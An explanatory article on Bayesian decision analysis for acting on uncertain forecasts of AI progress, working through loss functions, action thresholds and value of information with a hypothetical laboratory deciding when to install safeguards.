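# Bayesian Decision Analysis for Acting on Uncertain Estimates of AI Progress

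## How a forecast becomes a decision

Bayesian decision analysis is a method for choosing an action when its consequences depend on uncertain facts. The decision-maker lists the available actions, assigns probabilities to the uncertain facts, states how large a loss each mistake would cause, and chooses the action with the lowest average loss under those probabilities. A careful analyst then varies the probabilities and losses to check whether the same action is still best.

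Many decisions about artificial intelligence are of this kind. A government must set the date a rule takes effect, a laboratory must decide how much to spend on safeguards, and a firm must order computing capacity well before it needs it. All of them must commit before anyone knows how fast AI systems will improve.

### What estimates of AI progress measure

The most influential estimate comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. METR assembled 228 software tasks and worked out how long each one takes a professional engineer. An AI system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes with 50% probability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the horizon of GPT-4, an OpenAI model, at four minutes. The measure counts only the engineer's time, not the AI's, so a five-hour horizon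 does not mean that the system works for five hours.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score and covers a broader range of abilities than a set of software tasks can. However, its scale has no meaning outside the index, so readers can't picture what a score represents the way they can picture a four-minute task.

Time horizons and index scores describe existing AI systems, while a forecast arrival date concerns a system that does not exist yet. The forecaster specifies a capability, such as carrying out a serious cyberattack without human help, and gives a probability distribution over the date when the first system with that capability will appear. One way to produce this distribution is to extend the trend in time horizons and decide how long a horizon counts as arrival. Both steps add uncertainty that the original measurements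 did not have.

People with opposite aims act on the same estimates of AI progress. METR first published its plot of horizons against release dates in March 2025 and kept adding systems until May 2026. The plot shows horizons rising exponentially. Nguyen and Fithian presume that it has helped to convince investors of AI's future returns. They also credit it with helping to set off calls for a slowdown, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. The plot can support both investment and a slowdown because, as *From Data to Wisdom* (Eduardo, 2026) points out, even a well-supported prediction leaves the action open until somebody states the objectives and the acceptable risks.

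### The parts of a decision problem

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, describe a decision problem as a set of actions, a set of possible states of the world, and a function that assigns a value to every action in every state. One of the states is true, but the decision-maker does not know which. Economists usually write the function as a welfare to maximise, while statisticians write it as a loss to minimise, and the two differ only in sign. The decision-maker has to list the states beforehand, so the method handles known unknowns but gives no weight to a possibility that nobody listed.

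Suppose a laboratory must decide whether to install a costly security safeguard before it releases its next model. It can act (install the safeguard) or hold (release without it). The unknown state, θ, is whether the model will be able to carry out a serious cyberattack unaided.

Before any testing, the laboratory's staff think there is a 5% chance that it will. This is the prior, the probability distribution over the unknown state before the data come in. They then run a test. Suppose that 60% of dangerous models would trigger the test, and that 20% of harmless ones would trigger it too. These two percentages make up the likelihood, the probability of the observed result under each possible state. Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the posterior, the probability distribution over the unknown state once the data D are in:

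$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)}$$

Of 1,000 models in this position, 50 would be dangerous, and 30 of those would trigger the test. The other 950 would be harmless, but 190 of them would also trigger it. The probability that a model is dangerous is therefore 30 out of 220, or 13.6%, if it triggers the test, and 20 out of 780, or 2.6%, if it doesn't.

The last part is the loss function L(a, θ), a rule giving the cost of each action a in each possible state θ. If the laboratory knew θ, it would simply take the action with the smaller loss. Since it does not, it averages. The expected loss of an action is its loss weighted by the posterior:

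$$\mathbb{E}[L(a,\theta) \mid D] = \int L(a,\theta)\,p(\theta \mid D)\,d\theta$$

When θ has only two values, as here, the integral is a sum of two terms. When θ is a date or a growth rate, analysts seldom solve the integral by hand. They have a computer simulate a large number S of values from the posterior, θ₁ to θ_S. Each one is a posterior draw, and the average loss over the draws stands in for the integral:

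$$\mathbb{E}[L(a,\theta) \mid D] \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} L(a,\theta_s)$$

The Bayes action is the action with the lowest expected loss.

*Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (Ng and Imbens, 2026) applied this procedure to experiments in Amazon's supply chain on whether to launch a new policy or roll it back. Managers had judged each performance measure separately, and often struggled when a policy raised revenue but also required more investment. Under the new procedure, they state how much of one measure they would trade for another. The analyst then computes the loss from launching and from rolling back in every draw, averages each option's losses across the draws, and recommends the option with the lower average.

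Draws have a practical weakness for AI risk, where much of the expected loss can come from unlikely states. A thousand draws contain only about ten from an event with a probability of 1%, so their average can be badly off if the damage comes from that event. Taking more draws solves this problem and takes little compute, but it doesn't help if the posterior puts the wrong probability on the event.

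The method took about two decades to reach this form. Abraham Wald set out its main ideas in 1939, and *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) turned them into a general theory in which a statistical problem is a choice among actions and a rule for choosing is judged by the losses it leads to. Wald did not trust priors. When none was available, he favoured the minimax rule, which picks the option whose worst expected loss is smallest, according to *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011). In an interview, *The Early Statistical Years* (Fienberg, 2008), Howard Raiffa recalled that Wald's book was full of Bayesian rules, but only as a mathematical device for weeding out inferior ones. Leonard Savage took priors seriously as a guide to action. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first edition 1954), a probability measures one person's confidence in a proposition, and two reasonable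 people with the same evidence may differ. Raiffa's memoir, *Decision Analysis*, calls the book the "bible" of the Bayesians. *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 2000; first published 1961) developed techniques for applying these ideas to practical economic problems.

In Savage's view of probability, a posterior always belongs to somebody, so an AI laboratory and its regulator can hold different ones without either having made an error. People disagree about whether anyone's probabilities about advanced AI deserve much trust.

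### When to act

With two actions and one harmful event, the whole calculation shrinks to a threshold. Let p be the posterior probability of the event. Let C1 be the cost of acting needlessly and C2 the cost of failing to act, and count the right action in either state as costing nothing. Acting is a mistake only if the event does not happen, so its expected loss is (1 − p)C1. Holding is a mistake only if the event does happen, so its expected loss is pC2. Acting has the lower expected loss when pC2 > (1 − p)C1, which rearranges to

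$$p > \frac{C_1}{C_1 + C_2}$$

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes et al., 2026) uses this threshold to check whether small language models act consistently with their stated beliefs. In one case, a college can offer academic support to a student who may drop out. Needless support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so the college should offer support once the probability of dropping out passes 100/1,100, or 9.1%.

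Suppose the laboratory loses 1 by installing an unneeded safeguard and 9 by leaving a dangerous model without one. It should then install the safeguard when the probability of danger exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. At the prior of 5%, installing has an expected loss of 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 and holding off has one of 0.05 × 9 = 0.45, so the laboratory holds off. If the test comes back positive and the probability rises to 13.6%, the expected losses become 0.86 for installing and 1.23 for holding off. The laboratory then installs the safeguard, even though the model is still 86% likely to be harmless.

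The right action can be counted as free, even though a safeguard costs money when it turns out to be needed, because only the differences between actions matter. Suppose the safeguard costs 1 unit in every case and an attack on an unprotected system does 10 units of damage. If the danger is real, acting costs 1 and holding costs 10, so the cost of wrongly holding is the difference, 9. If there is no danger, acting costs 1 and holding costs nothing, so the cost of wrongly acting is 1. The costs of 1 and 9 could come from a case like this. Decision theorists call this difference regret. It is the loss from the chosen action minus the loss from the best action in the same state.

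The point matters more when the safeguard is imperfect. If the safeguard prevents only half of the damage and the danger is real, acting now costs 1 + 5 = 6 and holding costs 10. C2 therefore falls to 4, and the threshold rises to 20%. The laboratory's forecast is still 13.6%, so it should now hold. Doubt about whether a safeguard works can reverse the decision just as doubt about AI progress can, and an analyst who enters the full damage of 10 as C2 will miss this.

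### Why a median date is not enough

Public discussion of AI forecasts often focuses on a single date, typically the median, which is the date by which the forecaster thinks the capability has an even chance of arriving. Suppose the laboratory must decide whether to pay for safeguards for the next twelve months, again with costs of 1 and 9. Suppose also that two forecasters each supply ten draws for when the dangerous capability will arrive, in months from now.

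The narrow forecast consists of the draws 18, 20, 21, 23, 23, 25, 26, 27, 29 and 33. The wide one consists of 5, 9, 14, 18, 22, 26, 35, 48, 70 and 110. Both have a median of 24 months.

| Forecast | Median | Draws within 12 months | Expected loss of acting | Expected loss of holding | Bayes action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 24 months | 0 of 10 | 1.0 | 0 | Hold |
| Wide | 24 months | 2 of 10 | 0.8 | 1.8 | Act |

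The decision depends on the probability that the capability arrives within the year, and the median shows only that this probability is at most one half. The forecaster with the wide distribution is, if anything, more open to the capability being many years off, since the draws of 70 and 110 months are far later than any in the narrow forecast. The laboratory should still pay for safeguards because of the two early draws.

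*On the Role of Decision Theory in Uncertainty Analysis* (Keller, Parent and Pasanisi, 2010) notes that the median is the Bayes action when the action is itself a date and a month of error is equally bad in either direction. It also shows that some common engineering shortcuts amount to Bayesian decisions under a loss function that nobody explicitly chose. The same is true of planning around a median date. The planner in effect assumes that being a month late is no worse than being a month early, which few people would say about safeguards if asked.

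### Who sets the losses

A second laboratory might accept every draw in the wide forecast but assign a loss of 3, instead of 9, to failing to act. Its threshold for acting would then be 25%. Acting would still have an expected loss of 0.8, but holding would have one of 0.6, so this laboratory would wait. Because the two laboratories agree about AI progress and differ only in the loss they assign to failing to act, more data on AI progress might not lead them to the same decision.

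Part of their disagreement could be factual. Evidence can help answer how much damage an attack would do, or how many months of useful work a delay would lose. Other questions are value judgements, such as how much lost revenue equals one death, whether harm to outsiders counts as much as harm to shareholders, and how to treat people not yet born. The loss function has to contain an answer to each of these that arises. In 1939, Giocoli reports, Wald insisted that choosing the shape of the loss was a matter for neither mathematics nor statistics. Wald's later book treats the loss function as one of the givens of the problem, which somebody has to supply.

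Ronald Fisher, the leading statistician of his day, held that scientific inference should not try to put a cost on faulty judgements. This seems right for published forecasts, because many parties with different stakes will use them, and a forecaster who shaded the probabilities to suit one party would mislead the others. But whoever has to make the decision needs those costs. In their tests, Yamin and colleagues sometimes withhold one of the two costs. The correct response is then to report the probability, name the missing cost and make no recommendation. By that standard, a forecast of AI progress that comes with a policy recommendation is incomplete unless it also includes the costs.

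Numerical losses are hard to set and defend. Wald suggested that in such cases an analyst can often sort decisions into right and wrong and assign every wrong one a loss of 1. Applied to safeguards, this treats a needless precaution as being as bad as a catastrophe, and the threshold for acting becomes 50%. Cressie (2022) observes in *Decisions, decisions, decisions in an uncertain environment* that making no decision is also a decision with consequences, so putting it off doesn't avoid the problem. The threshold formula can also be used in reverse to find the relative losses that a choice implies. A government that accepts that the probability of serious harm is 20% and still does not act is behaving as though failing to act were at most four times as bad as acting needlessly.

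## Worked example: choosing a date for safeguards

Suppose a laboratory is preparing safeguards against a dangerous capability that no AI system has yet. The case is invented, with numbers small enough to check by hand. The capability will arrive in T months, and nobody knows T. The laboratory must choose a, the number of months from now in which the safeguards will be ready, and it must commit to that date today because hiring and contracts depend on it. A model of AI progress supplies ten equally likely posterior draws of T:

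9, 12, 15, 18, 21, 26, 31, 38, 50 and 80 months.

If a is larger than T, the safeguards are late and the laboratory goes a − T months without protection. If a is smaller than T, they are T − a months early, and the laboratory spends money sooner than it had to, perhaps on safeguards that don't fit the system that eventually arrives.

Half of the draws lie within 21 months, while the other half range from 26 to 80 months. Because the draws are so skewed, the choice of loss function can move the recommended date by years even though the forecast stays the same.

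### Squared error and absolute error

Squared error, the most common loss in statistics, is L(a, T) = (a − T)². Multiplying out the square and averaging over the posterior gives

$$\mathbb{E}[L] = a^2 - 2a\,\mathbb{E}[T] + \mathbb{E}[T^2]$$

The slope of this curve is 2a − 2E[T], which is zero when a equals E[T]. The Bayes action is therefore the posterior mean. The ten draws add up to 300, so their mean is 30, and the safeguards should be scheduled to be ready in 30 months.

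Under this plan the safeguards would be late in six draws out of ten because of the draw of 80 months. That draw misses the chosen date by 50 months, which squares to 2,500 and accounts for 60% of the expected loss. Squared error also treats being late as just as bad as being early by the same number of months, so the laboratory accepts probable lateness to avoid being very early.

Absolute error, L(a, T) = |a − T|, counts each month of error once. Setting the date a month later adds a month of error for every draw before the date and removes a month for every draw after it, so it lowers the expected loss as long as more draws lie after the date than before it. The Bayes action is therefore a median. With these ten draws, any date from 21 to 26 months is a median and has an expected loss of 15.0 months, against 15.8 for a date of 30 months. Gneiting (2009) notes in *Making and Evaluating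 Point Forecasts* that a Bayes action need not be unique and in some problems does not exist. Here, the laboratory can pick whichever date in the range suits it.

The gap between mean and median can cause much more trouble when the posterior has several peaks. *Probable Points and Credible Intervals, Part 2* (Bååth, 2015) gives a toy problem in which a search team must decide where to start looking for a robot lost on a 120-mile strip of land. The robot is probably in the forest or on the plains and is unlikely to be in the mountains between them. If the team minimizes expected absolute error, it starts in the forest. If it minimizes expected squared error, it starts in the mountains, because the mean falls there. A forecaster who thinks a capability will arrive either very soon or decades from now has a posterior like this, and its mean would be a date when the forecaster thinks the capability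 is unlikely to arrive.

This is a problem for anyone who publishes a single date. Asked for a "best guess" from the ten draws, one honest forecaster could answer 30 months and another 24. Gneiting shows that scoring such guesses can favor the worse forecaster. In a simulation of a volatile asset price, one forecaster knew the process that generated the data and always reported the true mean, while a "pessimist" reported 0.05 every day. The pessimist had a slightly lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. The informed forecaster lost only because absolute error rewards reporting the median rather than the mean. Gneiting recommends telling forecasters beforehand either which loss will apply or which feature of their distribution to report.

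### When lateness costs more

Now let each month of lateness cost k times as much as a month of earliness:

$$L(a,T) = \begin{cases} k\,(a-T) & \text{if } a > T \\ T-a & \text{if } a \le T \end{cases}$$

Moving the date back by a month now costs k for every draw already passed and saves 1 for every draw still ahead. The slope of the expected loss is k·P(T < a) − P(T > a). Setting it to zero gives

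$$P(T < a) = \frac{1}{1+k}$$

The Bayes action is the 1/(1 + k) quantile of the posterior, the date by which the capability has arrived with probability 1/(1 + k). The same probability is the threshold for acting in the two-action problem when the loss is 1 for acting needlessly and k for failing to act. In effect, the laboratory checks each month whether the probability that the capability has already arrived exceeds 1/(1 + k), and wants the safeguards in place when it does.

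With only ten draws, the answer is the first draw at which the share of draws reached is at least 1/(1 + k).

| Cost ratio k | Quantile 1/(1 + k) | Date | Draws in which safeguards are late | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 21 to 26 months | 4 or 5 of 10 | 15.0 |
| 3 | 25% | 15 months | 2 of 10 | 18.6 |
| 6 | 14.3% | 12 months | 1 of 10 | 20.1 |
| 12 | 7.7% | 9 months | 0 of 10 | 21.0 |

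For k = 3, the expected loss is 18.6 at 15 months and 19.2 at both 12 and 18. Moving the date from 12 months to 15 adds 3 a month to the loss in each of the two draws already reached and takes off 1 a month in each of the other eight, so the total over the draws falls by 2 a month. Moving it from 15 to 18 adds 9 a month to the total and takes off only 7, so the total rises by 2 a month.

Shopkeepers solve the same problem when they order stock. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newsvendor Inventory Problem*, a gift shop buys ornaments for $55 each in July, sells them for $80 before Christmas and sells any leftovers for $40. An unsold ornament loses $15, and a missed sale loses $25. The shop should therefore order the smallest quantity with at least a 62.5% chance of covering demand, which is 25/(25 + 15). Demand is 5, 6, 7 or 8 with probabilities of 20%, 25%, 30% and 25%, so the shop orders seven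 and expects a profit of $149, compared with $142 for six and $144 for eight.

The laboratory doesn't need to know k precisely, because any value between 4 and 9 gives a date of 12 months. Above 9, the date stays at 9 months, but only because the sample has no earlier draw. A laboratory that thinks being late is 99 times as bad as being early needs the 1% quantile, which ten draws are too few to estimate.

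The date depends on the shape of the loss as well as on the ratio k. Suppose the laboratory squares each error and then multiplies the squares for lateness by 3. *Bayesian Modal Regression for Forecast Combinations* (van Eijk and Ghosh, 2025) calls this the asymmetric quadratic loss and lists it among the usual alternatives to symmetric losses. The Bayes action is then 22.5 months, compared with 15 months under the same three-to-one weighting without squaring. Squaring gives more weight to draws far from the chosen date, which moves the date back towards the mean.

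### When damage compounds

Under the unequal linear loss, the tenth month without protection costs exactly as much as the first. That may be too mild if attackers learn from each success, or if AI systems grow more capable during the delay. The LINEX loss, short for linear-exponential, lets the damage compound:

$$L(a,T) = e^{b(a-T)} - b(a-T) - 1$$

Hal Varian introduced this loss function in 1975 in a paper on assessing real estate, and Zellner (1986), in *Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts*, used it to study economic forecasts. If b is positive, the loss rises almost exponentially with lateness and almost linearly with earliness. At b = 0.1, the loss is 0.72 for being ten months late and 0.37 for being ten months early, a ratio of about two to one. At thirty months, the losses are 16.1 and 2.05, a ratio of nearly eight to one.

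The Bayes action has an exact formula. Averaging the loss over the posterior gives

$$\mathbb{E}[L] = e^{ba}\,\mathbb{E}[e^{-bT}] - b\,(a - \mathbb{E}[T]) - 1$$

Its slope is zero when e^(ba) E[e^(−bT)] = 1, and solving for a gives

$$a^* = -\frac{1}{b}\ln \mathbb{E}[e^{-bT}]$$

At b = 0.1, the average of e^(−0.1T) over the ten draws is 0.1367. Dividing its natural logarithm, −1.99, by −0.1 gives 19.9, so the safeguards should be ready in 19.9 months. The earliest draw contributes 30% of the average and the latest 0.02%, so under this loss the date depends mainly on the possibility of early arrival.

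Claeskens and Hjort (2026) point out in *Focused Information Criteria* that LINEX loss is almost the same as squared error when b is close to zero. They suggest LINEX for forecasting flood levels, where predicting too low is worse than predicting too high. The laboratory's date is 28.1 months at b = 0.01, close to the mean of 30, and 11.3 months at b = 1.

Many textbooks apply LINEX to a normal posterior, because the Bayes action then simplifies to the mean minus half of b times the variance. The variance of the ten draws is 419.6, so this shortcut gives 30 − 21 = 9.0 months, eleven months earlier than the correct answer. A normal distribution with that mean and variance implies about a 7% probability that the capability arrived before today. Most of the variance in the actual draws comes from late arrivals, but the normal distribution is symmetric, so the shortcut treats early arrivals as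 an equal risk. *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* (1997) makes the general point that the best adjustment depends on features of the distribution beyond its mean and variance.

Zellner argued that a forecaster with an asymmetric loss should report a deliberately biased number, so a run of one-sided errors does not prove irrationality. He was responding to evidence that nearly all of a group of forecasters had underestimated inflation, and mostly overestimated real growth. Similarly, a laboratory that schedules its safeguards for 12 months from now is not necessarily predicting that the capability will arrive then. Its median could be 24 months and its k could be 6.

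### Counting only missed dates

A safety team might object that the size of the error doesn't matter, because it only needs the safeguards to be ready in time. Its loss is then 1 if a is larger than T and 0 otherwise, so its expected loss is the probability of being late.

Unfortunately, under this loss the best plan is to be ready as early as possible, whatever the forecast. Every date up to 9 months has an expected loss of zero on the ten draws. A continuous posterior would give some probability to arrival before any future date, so the best date would be today. Gneiting gives an example of the same failure in forecasting. When the loss is the percentage error, the best forecast of the simulated asset price is a positive number as close to zero as possible.

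The missing ingredient is a cost of earliness. Let each month of earliness cost 1 and a missed date cost M, however long the delay:

$$L(a,T) = \begin{cases} M & \text{if } a > T \\ T-a & \text{if } a \le T \end{cases}$$

With M = 25, the expected loss is 21.0 at 9 months, 20.8 at 12 months and 20.9 at 15. The laboratory should aim for 12 months and accept a 10% chance of missing the date.

With M = 20, the best date jumps to 80 months. Its expected loss is 18.0, while no date up to 21 months gets below 19.8. The switch happens at M = 22.7. Once a date has been missed, further delay adds nothing to this loss, so a laboratory willing to miss several early dates may as well wait for the last one. This is reasonable if all the harm comes at the moment the capability arrives, because safeguards that are a year late are then no worse than safeguards that are a month late. If the danger continues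 after arrival, the loss should rise with the length of the delay.

Giving up can also be the right answer in Bååth's search for the robot, because searching costs money. If the robot is worth only $1,000, the best plan is not to search. At $10,000, it is a short search of the cheapest terrain, with an expected profit of $835. If the loss had counted only failure to find the robot, the best plan in both cases would have been to search the whole strip.

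### Working with thousands of draws

Ten draws are enough to explain the method but too few for a real decision. With several thousand, a computer follows the same steps:

1. Draw several thousand values of T from the posterior and store them.
2. Pick a candidate date and compute its loss in every draw. With k = 3 and a date of 15 months, the ten losses above are 18, 9, 0, 3, 6, 11, 16, 23, 35 and 65.
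3. Average the losses. These ten average 18.6.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every other candidate date, and choose the date with the lowest average.
5. Go back to step 2 with the next loss function.

Bååth used this brute-force approach, trying every mile from 0 to 120. It works for any loss that can be programmed, even if there is no simple formula for the best action. *Decision Analysis*, a chapter in the manual for the widely used Bayesian modelling program Stan, explains that when there are too many actions to try them all, an optimisation program can search for the best one. The analyst should use the same stored draws for every date and every loss, so that an unusually early batch affects all the options and differences between recommendations cannot come from differences between samples.

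Averages over draws still contain some luck. If an event has probability p, its share of S independent draws has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{S}}$$

If an event has a probability of 0.1, the standard error of its simulated probability with 4,000 draws is about 0.005, so the simulated probability would usually fall between 0.09 and 0.11. Halving the error takes four times as many draws.

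The usual algorithms for sampling from a posterior produce draws that resemble the ones before them, so 4,000 of them may carry less information than 4,000 independent draws. Software reports an effective sample size to account for this. *How many iterations to run and how many digits to report* (Vehtari, 2020) uses summer temperatures in Finnish Lapland as an example. The estimated probability that they are rising by more than three degrees a century is 0.08, with a standard error of 0.0047 from about 3,300 effective draws. The estimated probability of a rise of more than four degrees is 0.005, with a standard error of 0.0012. The second error is about a quarter of the estimate, because so few draws show a rise that large.

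However, this kind of error usually has little effect on the choice of a date. Suppose the posterior is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of T follows a normal distribution. A median of 24 months and a standard deviation of 0.65 on the log scale give a curve close to the ten draws. With k = 12, the best date is 9.5 months, and an estimate of it from 4,000 independent draws would have a standard error of about 0.2 months, or less than a week. Changing k from 12 to 6 moves the date by two and a half months, so the laboratory would gain more from discussing k than from adding draws.

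### When one draw decides the answer

The standard error formula is reliable only if the quantity being averaged has a finite variance. A small mistake with LINEX can break this condition. Zellner defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, here a − T, while Van Eijk and Ghosh define it as the outcome minus the forecast, T − a. An analyst who copies the formula from one paper and the definition of the error from the other reverses the sign of b without noticing. The loss then grows exponentially with how early the safeguard is, and only about linearly with how late it is. Some planners might want this loss, for instance if the safeguard were a freeze on development whose economic cost compounds.

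At b = −0.1, the formula becomes

$$a^* = 10\,\ln \mathbb{E}[e^{0.1T}]$$

and the recommended date moves from 19.9 months to 57.8. The number e^(0.1T) is 2.5 for the draw of 9 months and 2,981 for the draw of 80 months, so that one draw supplies 92% of the average. Without it, the remaining nine would give a date of 33.4 months.

Replacing the draw of 80 months with one of 120 shows how much each loss depends on the late tail of the posterior.

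| Loss | Date if the last draw is 80 | Date if the last draw is 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 30 | 34 |
| Absolute error | 21 to 26 | 21 to 26 |
| Unequal linear, k = 3 | 15 | 15 |
| LINEX, b = 0.1 | 19.9 | 19.9 |
| LINEX, b = −0.1 | 57.8 | 97.0 |

Nobody has much evidence about whether a slow scenario for AI would take 80 months or 120. The laboratory does not need to settle that question under most of these losses, but under the last one the answer affects the choice of date more than everything else in the forecast.

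More draws would not help, because the expectation of e^(0.1T) is infinite under the lognormal posterior. As T grows, the probability density falls, but e^(0.1T) rises faster, so each later month adds more to the average than the month before. Every date then has an infinite expected loss, so no Bayes action exists, a possibility Gneiting mentions.

A simulation gives no sign of this, because any finite list of draws has a finite average. The average of S exponentials must be at least as large as the biggest of them divided by S, so the computed date is never earlier than

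$$T_{\max} - 10\,\ln S$$

where T_max is the latest draw. For the ten draws this floor is 80 − 23 = 57 months, almost the whole of the answer. Under the lognormal posterior, one draw in 10,000 is later than 269 months. A run of 10,000 draws whose latest value was 269 months would recommend a date of at least 177 months. One draw in a million is later than 527 months, which by the same reasoning puts the floor for a run of a million draws at 389 months. Each run prints a definite date, and the date keeps receding as the analyst adds draws to make it more precise.

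The original sign of b is safe because T cannot be negative. Safeguards due in 20 months can be at most 20 months late, and e^(−0.1T) always lies between 0 and 1. In general, safety depends on whether the tail on the side where the loss grows fastest thins out quickly enough to offset that growth. Unlike lateness, the unknown size of a disaster has no natural upper limit, so analysts who include damages in a loss function cannot count on the same protection.

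More common losses, such as squared error, can also fail. If a forecaster gives even a 5% probability to the capability never arriving, the mean of T is infinite and squared error cannot be used to choose a date. The quantile rule still works, which is a strong practical reason to prefer it for arrival dates. It requires only the probability that the capability arrives before a given date, and the difference in loss between any two dates remains finite.

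Banks ran into the problem when estimating how much capital they need to cover rare operational losses. *Estimation of Operational Risk Capital Charge under Parameter Uncertainty* (2009) considers a Pareto distribution for the size of a loss, which has a finite mean only if its tail parameter is above 1. If the posterior puts any probability on values of 1 or below, the predicted annual loss has an infinite mean. To avoid an infinite answer, the paper suggests restricting the prior to values above 1. That makes the calculation work, but the restriction doesn't come from the data. In economics, *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (2001) similarly finds that in a standard model of risk aversion, small changes in the assumed distributions or prior information can determine whether expected utility exists.

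*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) describes a check that catches many of these cases. It fits a curve to the largest values in a sample and estimates a tail index from it. If the index is below 0.5, the variance is finite. Between 0.5 and 1, the mean exists but the variance is infinite, and above about 0.7 the simulated averages become unreliable in practice. At 1 or more, there is no mean to estimate. The check was designed for a particular sampling method, but Stan's *Pareto diagnostics* describes it as usable for any expectation estimated from a finite sample. The analyst should apply it to the losses as well as to T, because lognormal draws of T have a finite mean and variance and would pass the check, while their exponentials have neither.

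Once the check fails, the laboratory has to change either the posterior or the loss. It could cut the posterior off at a latest possible date. With b = −0.1, the lognormal posterior gives a date of 65 months if the cut-off is 120 months and 144 months if it is 240. The cut-off therefore largely determines the date, and the laboratory would need a reason for it at least as good as its reasons for the rest of the forecast. Alternatively, the laboratory could cap the loss, because even a very premature safeguard can waste only so much money. It can at least check that cap against its own budget.

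## Act now, run a pilot, or wait

Sometimes a laboratory can't pick the date for its safeguards because money is available now and won't be again for a year. It must then choose between acting now and waiting. Suppose acting now costs 10 whatever happens, while waiting leads to no loss unless the capability arrives before month 12, in which case the loss is D. Only one of the ten arrival times drawn in the previous example, 9 months, is that early, so the expected loss from waiting is 0.1 × D.

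At D = 60, the expected loss is 6 for waiting and 10 for acting, so the laboratory should wait. At D = 120, the expected loss of waiting rises to 12, so the laboratory should act. The recommendation switches at the break-even value, D = 100.

### Break-even values

With break-even analysis, the laboratory doesn't need to estimate D exactly. Managers who disagree about whether an attack would cost 200 or 2,000 can still agree to act, because both figures are above the break-even point of 100. If their estimates run from 70 to 130, they have to settle the disagreement before deciding.

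The other assumptions have break-even values too. If D = 120 and acting costs 10, the laboratory should act when the probability of early arrival is above 10/120, or 8.3%. With the same D and a probability of 10%, it should act when acting costs less than 12. Ten draws give only a rough estimate of the probability. The lognormal curve that resembles them puts 14.3% of its probability before month 12, which lowers the break-even D from 100 to 70. A laboratory with D = 80 would wait if it used the draws but act if it used the curve, so it needs a better forecast. A laboratory with D = 300 does not, because it would act on either estimate.

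Vatsa and Eiers (2026) prove a general version of this point in *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*. An error in a probability does no harm unless a decision threshold lies between the estimate and the truth. One of their examples is a failed software test at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which may come from a real bug or a fluke. Dismissing a real bug wastes two developer-hours, removing a harmless code change wastes one, and asking a person to look takes fifteen minutes either way. The best move is to dismiss the failure if the probability of a bug is below 12.5%, remove the change if it is above 75%, and ask a person in between. Estimating 30% when the truth is 50% does no harm, because asking a person is best at both probabilities. Estimating 80% when the truth is 70% leads to removing the change when asking would be better, although this mistake wastes only three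 minutes on average.

Break-even values can mislead when an analyst changes only one assumption at a time. If D falls from 120 to 105, the laboratory should still act, because waiting has an expected loss of 10.5 and acting costs 10. It should also act if D stays at 120 and the cost of acting rises to 11. But if both change, waiting has an expected loss of 10.5 and acting costs 11, so the laboratory should wait. With only three assumptions, a simple rule covers every combination: the laboratory should act when the probability times D exceeds the cost of acting. Larger models rarely have such a simple rule. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (Kozlova and Yeomans, 2026) reviewed 131 papers that put a value on flexibility in investment, and found that the field relies far too heavily on changing one input at a time.

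### Best in nine draws out of ten

At D = 120, the laboratory should act, even though waiting is the better action in nine of the ten draws. Waiting reduces the loss by 10 in each of those nine draws, or 90 in total. In the tenth, it leads to a loss of 120 instead of 10, a regret of 110, which outweighs the 90.

The share of draws that favour an action does not reflect how much is at stake in each draw. Waiting would be best in 90% of draws whether D were 11, when paying 10 for safeguards would be foolish, or a million. An analyst who reports only that waiting is "90% likely to be the right choice" has therefore told the laboratory almost nothing about D. Choosing the action that is best in most draws amounts to Wald's shortcut of giving every wrong decision a loss of 1, which seldom suits decisions about safeguards.

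### What more information is worth

The laboratory could also try to learn more before it chooses. The value of perfect information is the fall in expected loss if the unknown quantity were revealed before the choice. Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2017), in *Value of Information*, trace the idea to Raiffa and Schlaifer and write it, for a choice among a finite number of actions, in a form equivalent to

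$$\text{VPI} = \min_a \mathbb{E}[L(a,\theta)] - \mathbb{E}\left[\min_a L(a,\theta)\right]$$

The laboratory computes the first term by picking one action for all the draws, and the second by picking the best action in each draw and averaging the losses. If it knew the arrival time, it would act only in the draw of 9 months, losing 10 in one draw out of ten, or 1 on average. At D = 60, its expected loss would fall from 6 to 1, so perfect information is worth 5. At D = 120, it would fall from 10 to 1, so perfect information is worth 9. No study of the arrival time can be worth more to the laboratory than perfect information.

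When several quantities are unknown, the value of partial perfect information is the fall in expected loss from learning one of them exactly. Suppose that the damage, D, is either 60 or 180, with equal probability, whatever the arrival time. The average is 120, so the laboratory acts, for a loss of 10. If it learned D, it would wait when D is 60 and act when D is 180. Its expected loss would be 8, the average of 6 and 10, so learning D is worth 2. Learning the arrival time is worth 9, and so is learning both. Once the laboratory knows the arrival time, learning D would not change its decision, because both values of D are greater than the loss from acting. If D were either 110 or 130, learning it would be worth nothing, because the laboratory would act in both cases.

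Real studies give imperfect information. The value of sample information is the amount by which a particular set of new data is expected to reduce the loss. Suppose the laboratory can run a test that is positive in 60% of cases in which the capability arrives within the year and in 20% of the others. The result will be positive 24% of the time. A positive result raises the probability of early arrival from 10% to 25%, and a negative one lowers it to 5.3%. At D = 120, the laboratory should act after a positive result and wait after a negative one. It then loses 10 in the 24% of cases in which it acts, and 120 in the 4% of cases in which the capability arrives early despite a negative result. The expected loss is 2.4 + 4.8 = 7.2, compared with 10 without the test, so the test is worth 2.8.

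| | D = 60 | D = 120 | D = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss of acting | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Expected loss of waiting | 6 | 12 | 30 |
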